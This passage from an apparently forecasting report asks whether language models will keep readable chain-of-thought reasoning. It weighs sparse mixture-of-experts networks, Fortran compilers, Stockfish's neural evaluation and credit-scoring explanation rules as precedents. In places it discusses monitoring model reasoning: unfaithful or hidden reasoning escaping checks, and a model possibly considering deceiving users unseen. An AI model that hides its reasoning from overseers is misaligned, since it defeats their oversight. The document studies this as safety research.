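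A language model could follow the second course by keeping its written reasoning while doing much deeper hidden work, which is the middle outcome for 2030. But Intel's translation was exact. If the internal operations gave a different result from the x86 instructions, engineers would treat it as a fault, and old programs would soon expose it. No similar check would expose an unfaithful chain of thought as long as the model's answers were right.

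The x86 interface also survived because customers' programs would have stopped working without it. Customers' software needs only the answer from a language model, and a model that reasoned in hidden states would still give its answer in text. The need for compatibility would therefore do little to preserve readable reasoning, unless developers' own training and monitoring tools came to depend on that reasoning as heavily as PC software depended on x86.

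## Dense and sparse neural networks

The third contest was between dense and sparse neural networks, and some of the companies that settled it will also decide whether to adopt hidden reasoning. A dense model uses all its weights on every token. A sparse model leaves some out, and engineers have tried two ways of doing this. A mixture of experts keeps all its weights but uses only a few on each token, and these vary from token to token. Pruning permanently sets individual weights to zero. Both methods could greatly reduce the arithmetic a model does, but only mixtures of experts have become common in leading models.

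### How a token reaches its experts

In a mixture of experts, some or all layers of the transformer have many separate multi-layer perceptrons, called experts, in place of the usual one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes what happens to a token in such a layer:

1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for this token.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
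3. The software sends the token's hidden state to those experts, which may be on other chips.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a share based on its score, adds up the results and returns the sum to the token's position.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer keeps the best two. In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced, the two remaining scores become shares that add up to 1. The top expert's share is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the other's is 0.27. (Their router also adds some random noise to the scores.) The layer's output for the token *x* is then

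0.73 × E₁(*x*) + 0.27 × E₂(*x*)

The other two experts do no work on this token, but the router may choose them for the next one.

A mixture of experts therefore has two sizes, its total weights and its active weights, which are the ones it uses on one token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives figures for a recently released model that has 23 mixture layers. Each layer has 128 experts, each with 9,977,856 weights. In each layer, a token goes through six of these experts, chosen by the router, and a shared expert that is twice as large.

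| | Total | Active on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights in all 23 layers | 29.83 billion | 1.84 billion |
| All other weights | 1.92 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Whole model | 31.75 billion | 3.75 billion |

The model uses about 12 percent of its weights on each token. The number of weights it uses largely determines the amount of arithmetic per token, while the total number determines how much memory it needs.

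### The case for sparse models, 2017 to 2021

Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that a network's capacity to absorb information depends on its number of weights, and that routing could add weights without a proportional increase in computation. They reported increasing capacity more than a thousandfold with only a small loss of computing efficiency. Their networks had a mixture layer between two recurrent layers.

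One of their tests used about 829 million words of news. The best earlier model did 151 million multiplications and additions per word. After ten passes through the text, it had a perplexity of 34.7, which means roughly that predicting the next word was as hard as guessing among 34.7 equally likely words. A sparse model reached 34.1 with 8.9 million operations per word, 17 times fewer. It trained for 15 hours on 16 graphics chips, while the earlier model took 59 hours on 32. Chip time therefore fell only about eightfold, partly because each chip did about a third fewer operations per second on the sparse model.

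The team's goal was a model with a trillion weights, which they thought should be possible with more hardware. They gave no date.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Earlier researchers had assumed that a router needed to compare at least two experts in order to learn. The paper's best-known claim is a sevenfold speed-up in training, measured against T5-Base, a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The speed-up was only 2.5 times against T5-Large, a dense model that did 3.5 times as much arithmetic. The lower figure is more useful to a developer, who could have spent the same money on a larger dense model. A much larger sparse model, with 1.6 trillion weights, reached a given quality four times as fast as the largest T5, which had 11 billion.

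These speed-ups were for predicting missing words, and the benefit was less consistent on other tasks. Fedus and colleagues found that the largest models' gains carried over better to factual questions than to reasoning. The model with 1.6 trillion weights did worse on a reading test than a sparse model that had a quarter as many weights but did far more arithmetic per token. A sceptic in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that extra experts mostly stored knowledge.

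Few developers used sparse models at the time. Fedus and colleagues attributed this to the models' complexity, the overhead of moving data between chips, and difficulties in training. They also cited Hooker's argument about hardware, since dense models and the chips that ran them had developed together.

### A forecast that the advantage would fade

In 2022 a team mostly at DeepMind published what looked like a serious objection. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models of different sizes, with up to 512 experts per layer, and fitted a formula to the results. In its simpler form, it reads

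log *L* = *a* log *N* + *b* log *E* + *c* log *N* log *E* + *d*

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is the number of active weights and *E* is the number of experts. The fitted *b* is negative, so more experts reduce the error. But *c* is positive, so they reduce it less in a larger model, and not at all once log *N* reaches −*b*/*c*. For the best of three routing methods, *b* was −0.108 and *c* was 0.009, which puts this limit at log *N* = 12, or a trillion active weights (the team's unrounded figure was 937 billion). The other two methods had limits of about 85 billion.

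The full formula also lets the benefit level off when there are very few or very many experts. With its published coefficients, changing from a dense model to one with 64 experts has these effects:

| Active weights | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 14 percent |
| 1 billion | 9 percent |
| 100 billion | 3 percent |
| About 1 trillion | None |

Clark and colleagues still hoped their results would encourage people to adopt routing, and pointed out that it would help up to a model size of more than 900 billion parameters. They also warned that this limit depended heavily on the amount of training text and should rise with more of it.

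The warning was important because they had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with a trillion active weights would have been trained on about one token for every eight weights, far too few to train it well. By comparison, Meta later trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Too little text probably hurts a sparse model more than a dense one, because each expert is trained on only a fraction of the tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares such formulas and shows that only Clark's left out the amount of training text.

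Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of text and dropped the usual practice of making each expert as large as the perceptron it replaced. They use "granularity" to mean how finely a designer divides the experts. At a granularity of 8, a layer with 64 experts becomes one with 512 experts, each an eighth of the size, and the router sends each token to eight experts instead of one. The number of active weights stays the same, but the router can choose among about 10¹⁷ combinations of experts rather than 64 experts.

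Their formula for the prediction error is

*L* = *c* + (*g*/*G*^γ + *a*)/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

where *G* is the granularity, *N* is now the total number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to more than 100 training runs. Greater granularity, more weights and more text each reduce the error, with diminishing returns.

Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they used the best settings for each design. A sparse model trained with 10²⁰ operations matched a dense one trained with 20 times as much computation, and beyond 10²⁵ operations the dense model needed more than 40 times as much. They attributed Clark's limit to the fixed amount of training text, which leaves very large models so undertrained that dense ones perform better.

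The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 40. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion weights, so the figure is a long extrapolation. The budgets also measure arithmetic, not time. In one test, a model with a granularity of 16 trained more slowly in wall-clock time than one with a granularity of 8, because the time spent on routing cancelled the gain.

### Meta's change of design

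In July 2024, five months after Krajewski's paper, Meta released a dense model with 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose a standard dense transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If Krajewski's formula held at that scale, a sparse model could have matched it with a twentieth to a fortieth of the computation. Meta either didn't believe the saving would be that large or thought the risk of a failed training run was too great.

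Nine months later, Meta switched designs and introduced its first mixtures of experts. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said that, for a fixed training budget, they gave higher quality than a dense model. Llama 4 Maverick has almost as many weights as the largest Llama 3 model, but it uses 17 billion of them per token, while the Llama 3 model uses all 405 billion.

Meta also announced a sparse model called Behemoth, with 288 billion active weights out of nearly two trillion. According to *llama 4*, a page on a personal website, the company abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. Meta still did not return to dense designs. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total and 42 billion active weights, which imply another sparse model.

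Other developers had switched earlier. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, used an ordinary routing method. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), it showed that an open model of this kind could be trained and put to practical use, and that outsiders could reproduce it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot then built larger models with more and smaller experts, in line with Krajewski's results. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists the number of experts in several of these models.

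| Model | Released | Experts per mixture layer | Total weights | Active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 2024 | None | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 128 | 400 billion | 17 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 128 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
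| Muse Spark Open | 2026 | Not stated | 816 billion | 42 billion |

Mixtral used more than a quarter of its weights on each token, while the later sparse models use between 3 and 10 percent. Models with a trillion weights, the goal in 2017, are no longer unusual. Mistral's newest large model has that many (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

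Less is known about closed models, because most of their developers don't publish the designs. Google has said that Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 are mixtures of experts. OpenAI has not described the design of its main models, but the open models it released in 2025 were also mixtures of experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this design the main way commercial systems gain capacity without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. Most leading closed models are therefore probably sparse.

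### What engineers had to solve first

Shazeer and colleagues had noticed that a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. These get more training, so they improve faster and the router chooses them even more. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven use. In the Switch Transformer it is

α × *N* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of tokens sent to an expert, and *P* is the average probability the router assigned to that expert. If four experts are used equally, each share is a quarter and the penalty is α, but it rises to 4α if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which was enough to balance the load without interfering with the model's training on its main task. DeepSeek-V3 later relied mainly on small adjustments to the router's scores and kept only a very weak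 penalty of this kind.

Chips also work best on large batches, and routing splits a batch up. If a chip has 1,024 tokens and each goes to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives only 16 tokens on average. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the tokens from many chips, so that with 16 chips each expert would get 256. They also processed all the positions in a text together. They suspected that a recurrent mixture of experts would be even more powerful, but saw that it would prevent them from processing positions together, because each position could be processed only after the one before it. Today's designs that carry a hidden state from step to step have the same limitation.

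Pooling tokens means sending them between chips over a network that is much slower than the chips. Larger experts help because they do more arithmetic on each token they receive. Fine-grained experts make the problem harder, so developers had to improve their software before they could use hundreds of them.

The main remaining drawback is memory use, since every expert has to stay loaded in case the router picks it. Meta says that Muse Spark Open fits on two desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Reading the active weights for one token takes about 0.035 seconds at one byte per weight and Meta's figure of 1.2 terabytes per second, while reading all 816 billion weights would take 0.68 seconds. The model therefore needs the memory of a very large network but runs at about the speed of a much smaller one. Looped transformers do the opposite, saving memory by reusing weights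 but doing more arithmetic for each token.

Training stability, Meta's concern in 2024, was a real problem. Fedus and colleagues saw training fail when they stored all numbers in a 16-bit format. Using 32 bits only inside the router fixed this without losing speed, and smaller starting weights also helped. But one of their largest models still became unstable at times, and they listed the problem as unsolved.

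A shortage of fresh training text may also hurt sparse models more than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense models with sparse ones of up to 8.5 billion weights and found that the sparse ones overfit more to repeated data, meaning they were more prone to learn the particular text instead of general patterns. This could narrow their advantage over dense models without removing it.

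### Why pruning saved so little time

Pruning seemed at least as promising, because many weights in a trained network contribute little. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed almost nine tenths of the weights in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, without losing accuracy. In principle, a network with nine tenths of its weights at zero needs only a tenth of the multiplications.

Graphics chips can't take full advantage of this because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When zeros are scattered through a block, the chip either multiplies by them anyway or spends time finding the remaining weights. Fedus and colleagues noted in 2021 that chips and software were still designed for dense multiplication, and chose mixtures of experts because such hardware could run this form of sparsity efficiently. Each expert is a dense block, which the chip can skip completely or run at full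 speed.

In 2020, the chipmaker Nvidia offered a compromise called structured sparsity. Its chips could do up to twice as many multiplications per second if two of every four neighbouring weights were zero. When Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned a language model with 175 billion weights to this pattern in 2023, individual layers ran about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. The gain for a whole model is smaller, because pruning doesn't speed up every part of the work. Llama 4 Maverick uses about one twenty-fourth of its weights per token, compared with half under Nvidia's pattern.

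Pruning has been more useful for making small models out of large ones. Engineers remove entire neurons or layers and retrain the rest, which produces a smaller dense network that runs well on any chip. Meta made two small Llama 3.2 models this way in 2024. Pruning is still a warning about efficiency arguments, because most of its theoretical gain disappeared on the chips that developers owned.

### Sparse models and hidden depth

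Mixtures of experts apparently did not make reasoning harder to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points. The calculator gave 4,096 for a simple mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active and 91 billion total weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active weights.

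The comparison is uneven because the sparse design was an untrained model with 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma has 48 layers and the calculation used its full context. The difference in context hardly matters, since it accounts for only 128 steps of Gemma's depth by the team's manual formula. The number of layers matters much more, and the team could have chosen a deeper sparse design. Routing does not shorten the path through a layer, because a token still goes through attention and then an expert.

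A better reason to expect lower depth is that developers use experts to add weights without adding layers. If depth rises with the fourth root of active weights, as Sheffield and colleagues found, a dense model with 405 billion weights would be about 2.2 times as deep as a sparse one with 17 billion active. Depth varies a good deal among actual models. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61, but Qwen3-235B has 94. Extra experts might also let a model do more in a single pass, for instance by storing facts it would otherwise have to work out, and measuring depth would not capture this.

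Sparse networks gave developers a large gain in efficiency without requiring them to give up readable reasoning. Their decision to adopt these networks is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they had to choose between the two.

### The score

| Argument | Winner | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, 2017: routing adds capacity at little extra computing cost | Right | Right | No date given; it took seven or eight years |
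| Fedus and colleagues, 2021: sparse models beat dense ones for the same time and computation | Right | Right, but the sevenfold figure comes from the most favourable comparison | No date given; it took three or four years |
| Clark and colleagues, 2022: the advantage shrinks as models grow | Favoured sparse models below the limit, so right | The limit depended on a fixed amount of text, as they warned | Not applicable |
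| Krajewski and colleagues, 2024: the advantage grows with scale | Right | Probably right; the fortyfold figure is untested | No date given |
| Meta, 2024: dense models are safer to train | Wrong within a year | A real problem, but one that engineers could manage | Not applicable |
| The case for pruning, from 2015: most weights can go, and most of the cost with them | Wrong for leading models | Right about the weights, wrong about the chips | No date given |

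This contest supports the rule that the more efficient design wins, provided that it is also more efficient on real hardware. It also shows how a forecast can fail when it relies on experiments that hold fixed something developers can change. A study that finds hidden reasoning no better than text at one model size, or with one amount of training, could mislead in the same way.

The change to sparse models was also easy in some respects. Developers replaced one component and kept their chips, their training text and the practice of training on all positions at once. A looped transformer would let them keep most of this, but replacing written tokens with hidden states would not.

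Engineers needed most of a decade to make sparse models dependable, but Meta then switched its flagship model to a sparse design in nine months. Researchers published Coconut, the early continuous-thought model, in late 2024, so a similar delay of seven or eight years would put general adoption of continuous thought in about 2032. If researchers solve the training problem sooner, adoption could come several years earlier, because leading developers now release new models often and would not have to wait for customers to replace anything.

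## Compilers, chess engines and credit scores: cases where readability was at stake

In three cases, people had to weigh a form they could read against one that promised to work better, whereas readability was only a side issue in the contests over processors and sparse networks. Each of the three ended differently. Programmers adopted a readable language in the late 1950s and kept it. Chess programmers replaced readable rules with a neural network and later deleted the rules. American lenders used readable scoring formulas for decades, under a law that requires them to explain refusals, and have since moved partway towards opaque models.

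### Fortran and the programmers who doubted it

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or in assembly language, in which a line usually stands for a single machine instruction. Fortran, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, let them write formulas instead. This line calculates one solution of a quadratic equation:

ROOT = (−(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 − A*C))/A

A compiler then turned the line into machine instructions. John Backus, who led the IBM team, recalled in a 1978 talk, *Transcript of Presentation*, that almost all programmers firmly believed no such system could produce code comparable to their own. They had good reason, because earlier systems had slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, according to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981).

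The 704 made the problem harder. Older machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so programs spent most of their time in slow arithmetic routines, and inefficiency elsewhere made little difference. The 704 did this arithmetic about ten times as fast. If a hand-written program on an older machine spends 90 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on bookkeeping, a compiler that doubles the bookkeeping time makes it 10 percent slower. If the arithmetic takes only 9 seconds, the same compiler makes the program 53 percent slower (29 seconds against 19).

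Backus's team thought that if Fortran programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, few people would accept the system, so they put most of their effort into the compiler. For example, they designed it to avoid unnecessary multiplication when a program looked up numbers in a table. If a table is stored column by column, with 20 numbers in each column, a program can find any entry by multiplying its column number by 20 and adding its row number. When the program moves along a row, however, each entry is 20 places after the last, so a good programmer would just add 20 each time. The compiler recognised loops in which it could do the same.

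*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a job for which a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues admitted that one case chosen by the system's designers is seldom a good measure.

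Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, gave better evidence a year later, citing the cost records of the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers. A working instruction produced with Fortran cost about a quarter as much as one written by hand. Users also reported that the programs ran at about the same speed, although Backus gave no table of timings. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, added that compiled programs usually compared well with hand-written ones, provided that the programmer wrote loops in the form the compiler could optimise.

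All of these reports come from people close to the project, and none measures the loss of speed precisely. But customers, who were paying for the machine time, adopted Fortran quickly. By the autumn of 1958, about a year and a half after its release, it was producing more than half the instructions for some 66 machines.

Speed mattered so much because it decided whether the saving in labour was worth having. Programming and debugging made up between half and three quarters of the cost of solving a problem. If Fortran cut that part to a quarter, a job that cost $100 by hand would have cost roughly this much:

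| Share of programming and debugging in the original cost | Fortran at full speed | Fortran at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | $44 | $69 |
| One half | $63 | $113 |

If Fortran programs had run at half the speed of hand-written code, they would still have saved money on jobs that took a lot of programming. But they would have lost money on jobs that mainly used machine time, such as the large aerospace calculations for which many customers bought the 704. So the fear about speed was reasonable, and the readable form won only after it had become nearly as fast.

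People did give up some understanding. The compiler rearranged calculations so thoroughly that the team often thought its output was wrong until they studied it. Some jumps in the machine code corresponded to nothing in the original program. Yet when the first run of the four-hour job gave wrong answers, the programmer found the error in a Fortran statement without looking at the contents of the machine's memory. Most programmers could stop reading machine code because they could find their mistakes in the readable version and test the compiled program by running it. By the time of RISC, designers could choose instructions to suit compilers rather than people.

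### A chess engine drops its hand-written rules

A chess program looks ahead through many possible moves, but it can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. For many years people wrote these functions by hand. In a simplified version, an extra pawn might be worth 1.00, a badly placed pawn −0.20 and a safer king 0.30, for a total of 1.10. Anyone who plays chess could read the list and see why the program gave a position its score.

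Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, used a function of this kind. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which shogi (Japanese chess) programmers had used first. The network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

The first version looked at the board twice, once from each king's point of view. Each half had an input for every combination of the king's square, another piece's kind and that piece's square. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this makes

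64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs

where 10 is the number of kinds of piece other than kings, counting the colours separately, and the extra 1 is left over from shogi. Each input that is switched on adds its own list of 256 weights to a running total. With 30 pieces besides the kings, computing the total from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. But an ordinary move switches one input off and another on, so the program can subtract one list and add another, which takes 512 operations. A few small layers then turn the totals into an evaluation. The design is fast enough for an ordinary processor, but nobody can read a reason for a move from some ten million weights.

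The developers tested the network in 60,000 very fast games against the hand-written version. It won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, which is a score of 63 percent if a draw counts as half a win. Chess players convert scores into Elo points, a rating scale on which

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

for a player rated *d* points higher. A score of 63 percent corresponds to a lead of 93 points. In a second test of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points.

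NNUE won even though it slowed the search. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that draws on the project's documentation, says the program examined about half as many positions per second with the network. Better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Someone who compared only the compute needed for one evaluation would have picked the wrong winner, and a forecaster could make the same mistake by comparing hidden and written reasoning only on the compute needed for each step.

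For three years Stockfish used both a neural network and its older, readable evaluation function. Later in August 2020 the developers restricted the network to positions where material was fairly equal, and used the old function for the rest. *Stockfish NNUE* puts the benefit at up to 10 percent more speed and 20 more Elo points. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reported a total gain of 130 points over the previous release, which included the effect of other improvements. The developers thus kept the readable function for its speed rather than its readability.

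Stockfish's developers removed its classical evaluation function in July 2023. In a note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called the function "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the program's strength. It took up about a quarter of the code, and it had not given them the ideas they hoped for on improving the network. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points, a loss the developers accepted to avoid the upkeep. Version 16.1 was the first release without the old function, and it used a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. Version 19, from 2026, dropped that network too, according to Stockfish's release notes.

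Some users regretted the change. In a forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one called NNUE a black box that added strength but sacrificed style. Another pointed out that the old function's factors matched the principles of Wilhelm Steinitz, the nineteenth-century world champion whose ideas fill strategy books. A third thought Stockfish with only the hand-written function was still among the 15 strongest programs. It was therefore far stronger than any person and could still have served people who wanted reasons. In the same thread, amchess (2023) complained that the developers cared only about playing strength. The function survives in ShashChess, a program derived from Stockfish. By the project's own estimate, the function was by then about 250 points weaker than the network and would score only 19 percent against it.

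### Sutton's bitter lesson

A year and a half before Stockfish adopted its network, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a general prediction of such results in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers build their own knowledge into a system because it helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that learn or search with it overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton concluded that people should build in only the means of discovery, not what they have already discovered.

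Stockfish's evaluation function fits this lesson well. Experts had spent years writing their chess knowledge into it and tuning it, and a network that learned from examples outperformed it at the first serious attempt. If readable reasoning is also human knowledge built into a machine, the lesson suggests that a learned alternative will surpass it too.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a serious objection within days, in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the successful learning systems also contain a great deal of human design. Image networks, for instance, can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people built that ability into their structure. Brooks thought researchers still needed ingenuity but had moved it to a different part of the system.

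Stockfish is also evidence for Brooks's view. People designed its network around the king's position and the small changes that a move makes, and they wrote the search that uses it. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant ones for threats, so people are still choosing the network's inputs. Learned weights did replace the hand-written values, as the lesson implied, but knowledge of chess remains useful in the design.

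Both sides of the debate over hidden reasoning can cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson." People who expect hidden reasoning can argue that words are a human invention and that a model should find its own medium. Those who expect text to last can reply that a chain of thought is already a general way to use more computation, because the model can write for longer on harder problems. Reinforcement learning improves written reasoning without anyone telling the model what to write. Sutton's argument is a good reason to doubt that hand-written rules will survive, but it doesn't determine whether learned reasoning will be in text or in hidden states.

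### Why American lenders must give reasons

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, to give rejected applicants the right to a statement of reasons. Applicants could then learn what to improve or spot a mistake, and lenders would find it harder to hide discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires lenders to state the principal reasons specifically, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

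A traditional scorecard makes this easy. It gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. One method that the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 60 | 75 | 15 |
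| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 30 | None |
| Total | 165 | 205 | |

The lender would first cite the share of credit limits the applicant was using, then the applicant's payment record. Both reasons come directly from the calculation that produced the refusal.

In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender needs a further method to divide the lost points among them. Suppose heavy debt alone lowers a score by 10 points and a short credit history alone has no effect, but the two together lower it by 30. One method measures how many points the applicant would regain if each problem were removed separately, which gives 30 for debt and 20 for history. A popular method based on Shapley values, from game theory, averages each problem's effect over the possible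 orders of adding them, which gives 20 and 10. Both methods rank debt first here, but with many factors they can rank the reasons differently.

The law allows complex models but requires lenders to give reasons, though the commentary says they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders not to use models too complex for them to give accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from regulation, and in November it proposed to narrow several other parts of Regulation B. Neither step removed the duty to give specific reasons, which is in the Act itself.

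Scorecards and similar simple formulas remain common, particularly at banks, but lenders and scoring companies have also found ways to use opaque models under this rule. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, developed a neural network whose score can never fall when a factor improves, so reasons can be assigned much as they are with a scorecard. The online lender Upstart uses machine-learning models with more than a thousand variables and still sends refused applicants the reasons for the refusal. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, said it would let lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a score whose makers used machine learning to assess people with little recent credit activity.

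It is hard to say how much the law did to keep simple models in use. Banks also have to show regulators that they have tested their models, and a simple formula is cheaper to test and maintain. If complex models were only slightly more accurate, banks gave up little by complying with the law.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. When the data form a table with meaningful columns and have been carefully prepared, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

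Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and colleagues produced a rule list that predicts another arrest within two years for only three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, while a simple formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67 percent.

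In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities held a contest in which teams had to build a black box from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and found that it predicted about as well as the black boxes they tried.

Rudin also objects to after-the-fact explanations. If a simple explanation agrees with a complex model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in their case. If it agreed every time, the lender could use the explanation in place of the model. The objection applies equally to a summary that a language model writes after hidden reasoning.

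One reply is that a small gap can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year, 5.0 percent of borrowers default, and each default costs $6,000. If a complex model cuts the default rate to 4.8 percent on the same number of loans, the lender saves $1.2 million a year. That improvement, two fewer defaults per thousand borrowers, could be too small to detect in a contest with 10,000 applications.

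In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess model a regulator who can absorb only limited information about a lender's algorithm. They show that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the best model is complex enough and the lender's aims don't differ too much from the regulator's. Under those conditions, audits aimed at the most likely kind of harm can do better. The second condition is hard to meet for AI systems, since the main reason to monitor a model's reasoning is that its aims may differ from those its developers intended.

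Rudin's claim is also well supported only for tables of meaningful facts in which much of the outcome depends on chance. COMPAS's 65 percent accuracy suggests that there may be little more to predict in such cases. Chess has no such limit, and a hand-written function that experts had tuned for years lost there by a wide margin. Long reasoning in mathematics or programming seems closer to chess, because harder thinking keeps producing better answers. The small gaps in Rudin's examples are therefore weak evidence that hidden reasoning would gain little.

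### Four conditions

Scored in the same way as the earlier contests, the predictions come out as follows:

| Argument | Winner | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most programmers, about 1954: no automatic system can match hand-written code | Wrong | True of the systems they knew | Overtaken within four years |
| Backus's team, 1954: compiled programs will run about as fast | Right | Right | The compiler took more than two years; they expected six months |
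| Sutton, 2019: general methods that use computation beat built-in knowledge | Right for chess evaluation | Mostly right, though people still design the inputs | No date given; chess took about a year and a half |
| Rudin, 2019: readable models can often match black boxes in high-stakes decisions | A recommendation, with mixed uptake in lending | Right for several sets of data | Not applicable |

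The cases differed in four ways that could explain why they ended differently.

| Condition | Compilers | Chess engines | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the readable form cost | Little speed, and it saved much labour | About 90 Elo points at first, 250 later | Often little accuracy, though sometimes enough to matter |
| Who bore the cost of opacity | Programmers and their employers | Players who wanted reasons | Refused applicants |
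| Whether a rule bound every competitor | No | No | Yes, within the United States |
| Whether people could check results without reading the process | Yes, by running the program | Yes, by playing thousands of games | Only in part |

Compilers and chess engines make the most useful comparison because no rule required readability in either case and people could easily check the results in both. The clearest difference was the size of the efficiency gap. Programmers kept the readable form when it was almost as efficient as the alternative, while Stockfish's developers abandoned it as their main method within months when the alternative was 90 Elo points stronger. The two groups also had somewhat different stakes in readability. Programmers who wrote in Fortran benefited directly from being able to read it, whereas the readability that Stockfish's developers gave up mattered more to some of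 their users than to the developers themselves.

Credit scoring differs from chess on all four conditions, so it can't show which of them kept simple models in use. It does show that a common rule can influence what companies build. Every American lender has to give reasons, so none loses business to a domestic competitor by doing so, and scoring companies had a motive to design networks that could supply reasons. But a rule that requires only reasons lets companies replace the readable process with an opaque one accompanied by an explanation. To protect readable reasoning in AI, a rule would have to apply to the reasoning itself.

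A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its profits reflect only some of its mistakes. A refused applicant has almost nothing to go on except the stated reasons. Developers of language models have a similar problem. They can check a proof or a program without reading how the model arrived at it, which makes readable reasoning seem dispensable on the tasks where companies measure progress most closely. But a correct answer does not show whether the model considered deceiving its users along the way.

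## Estimating the gain from looped transformers

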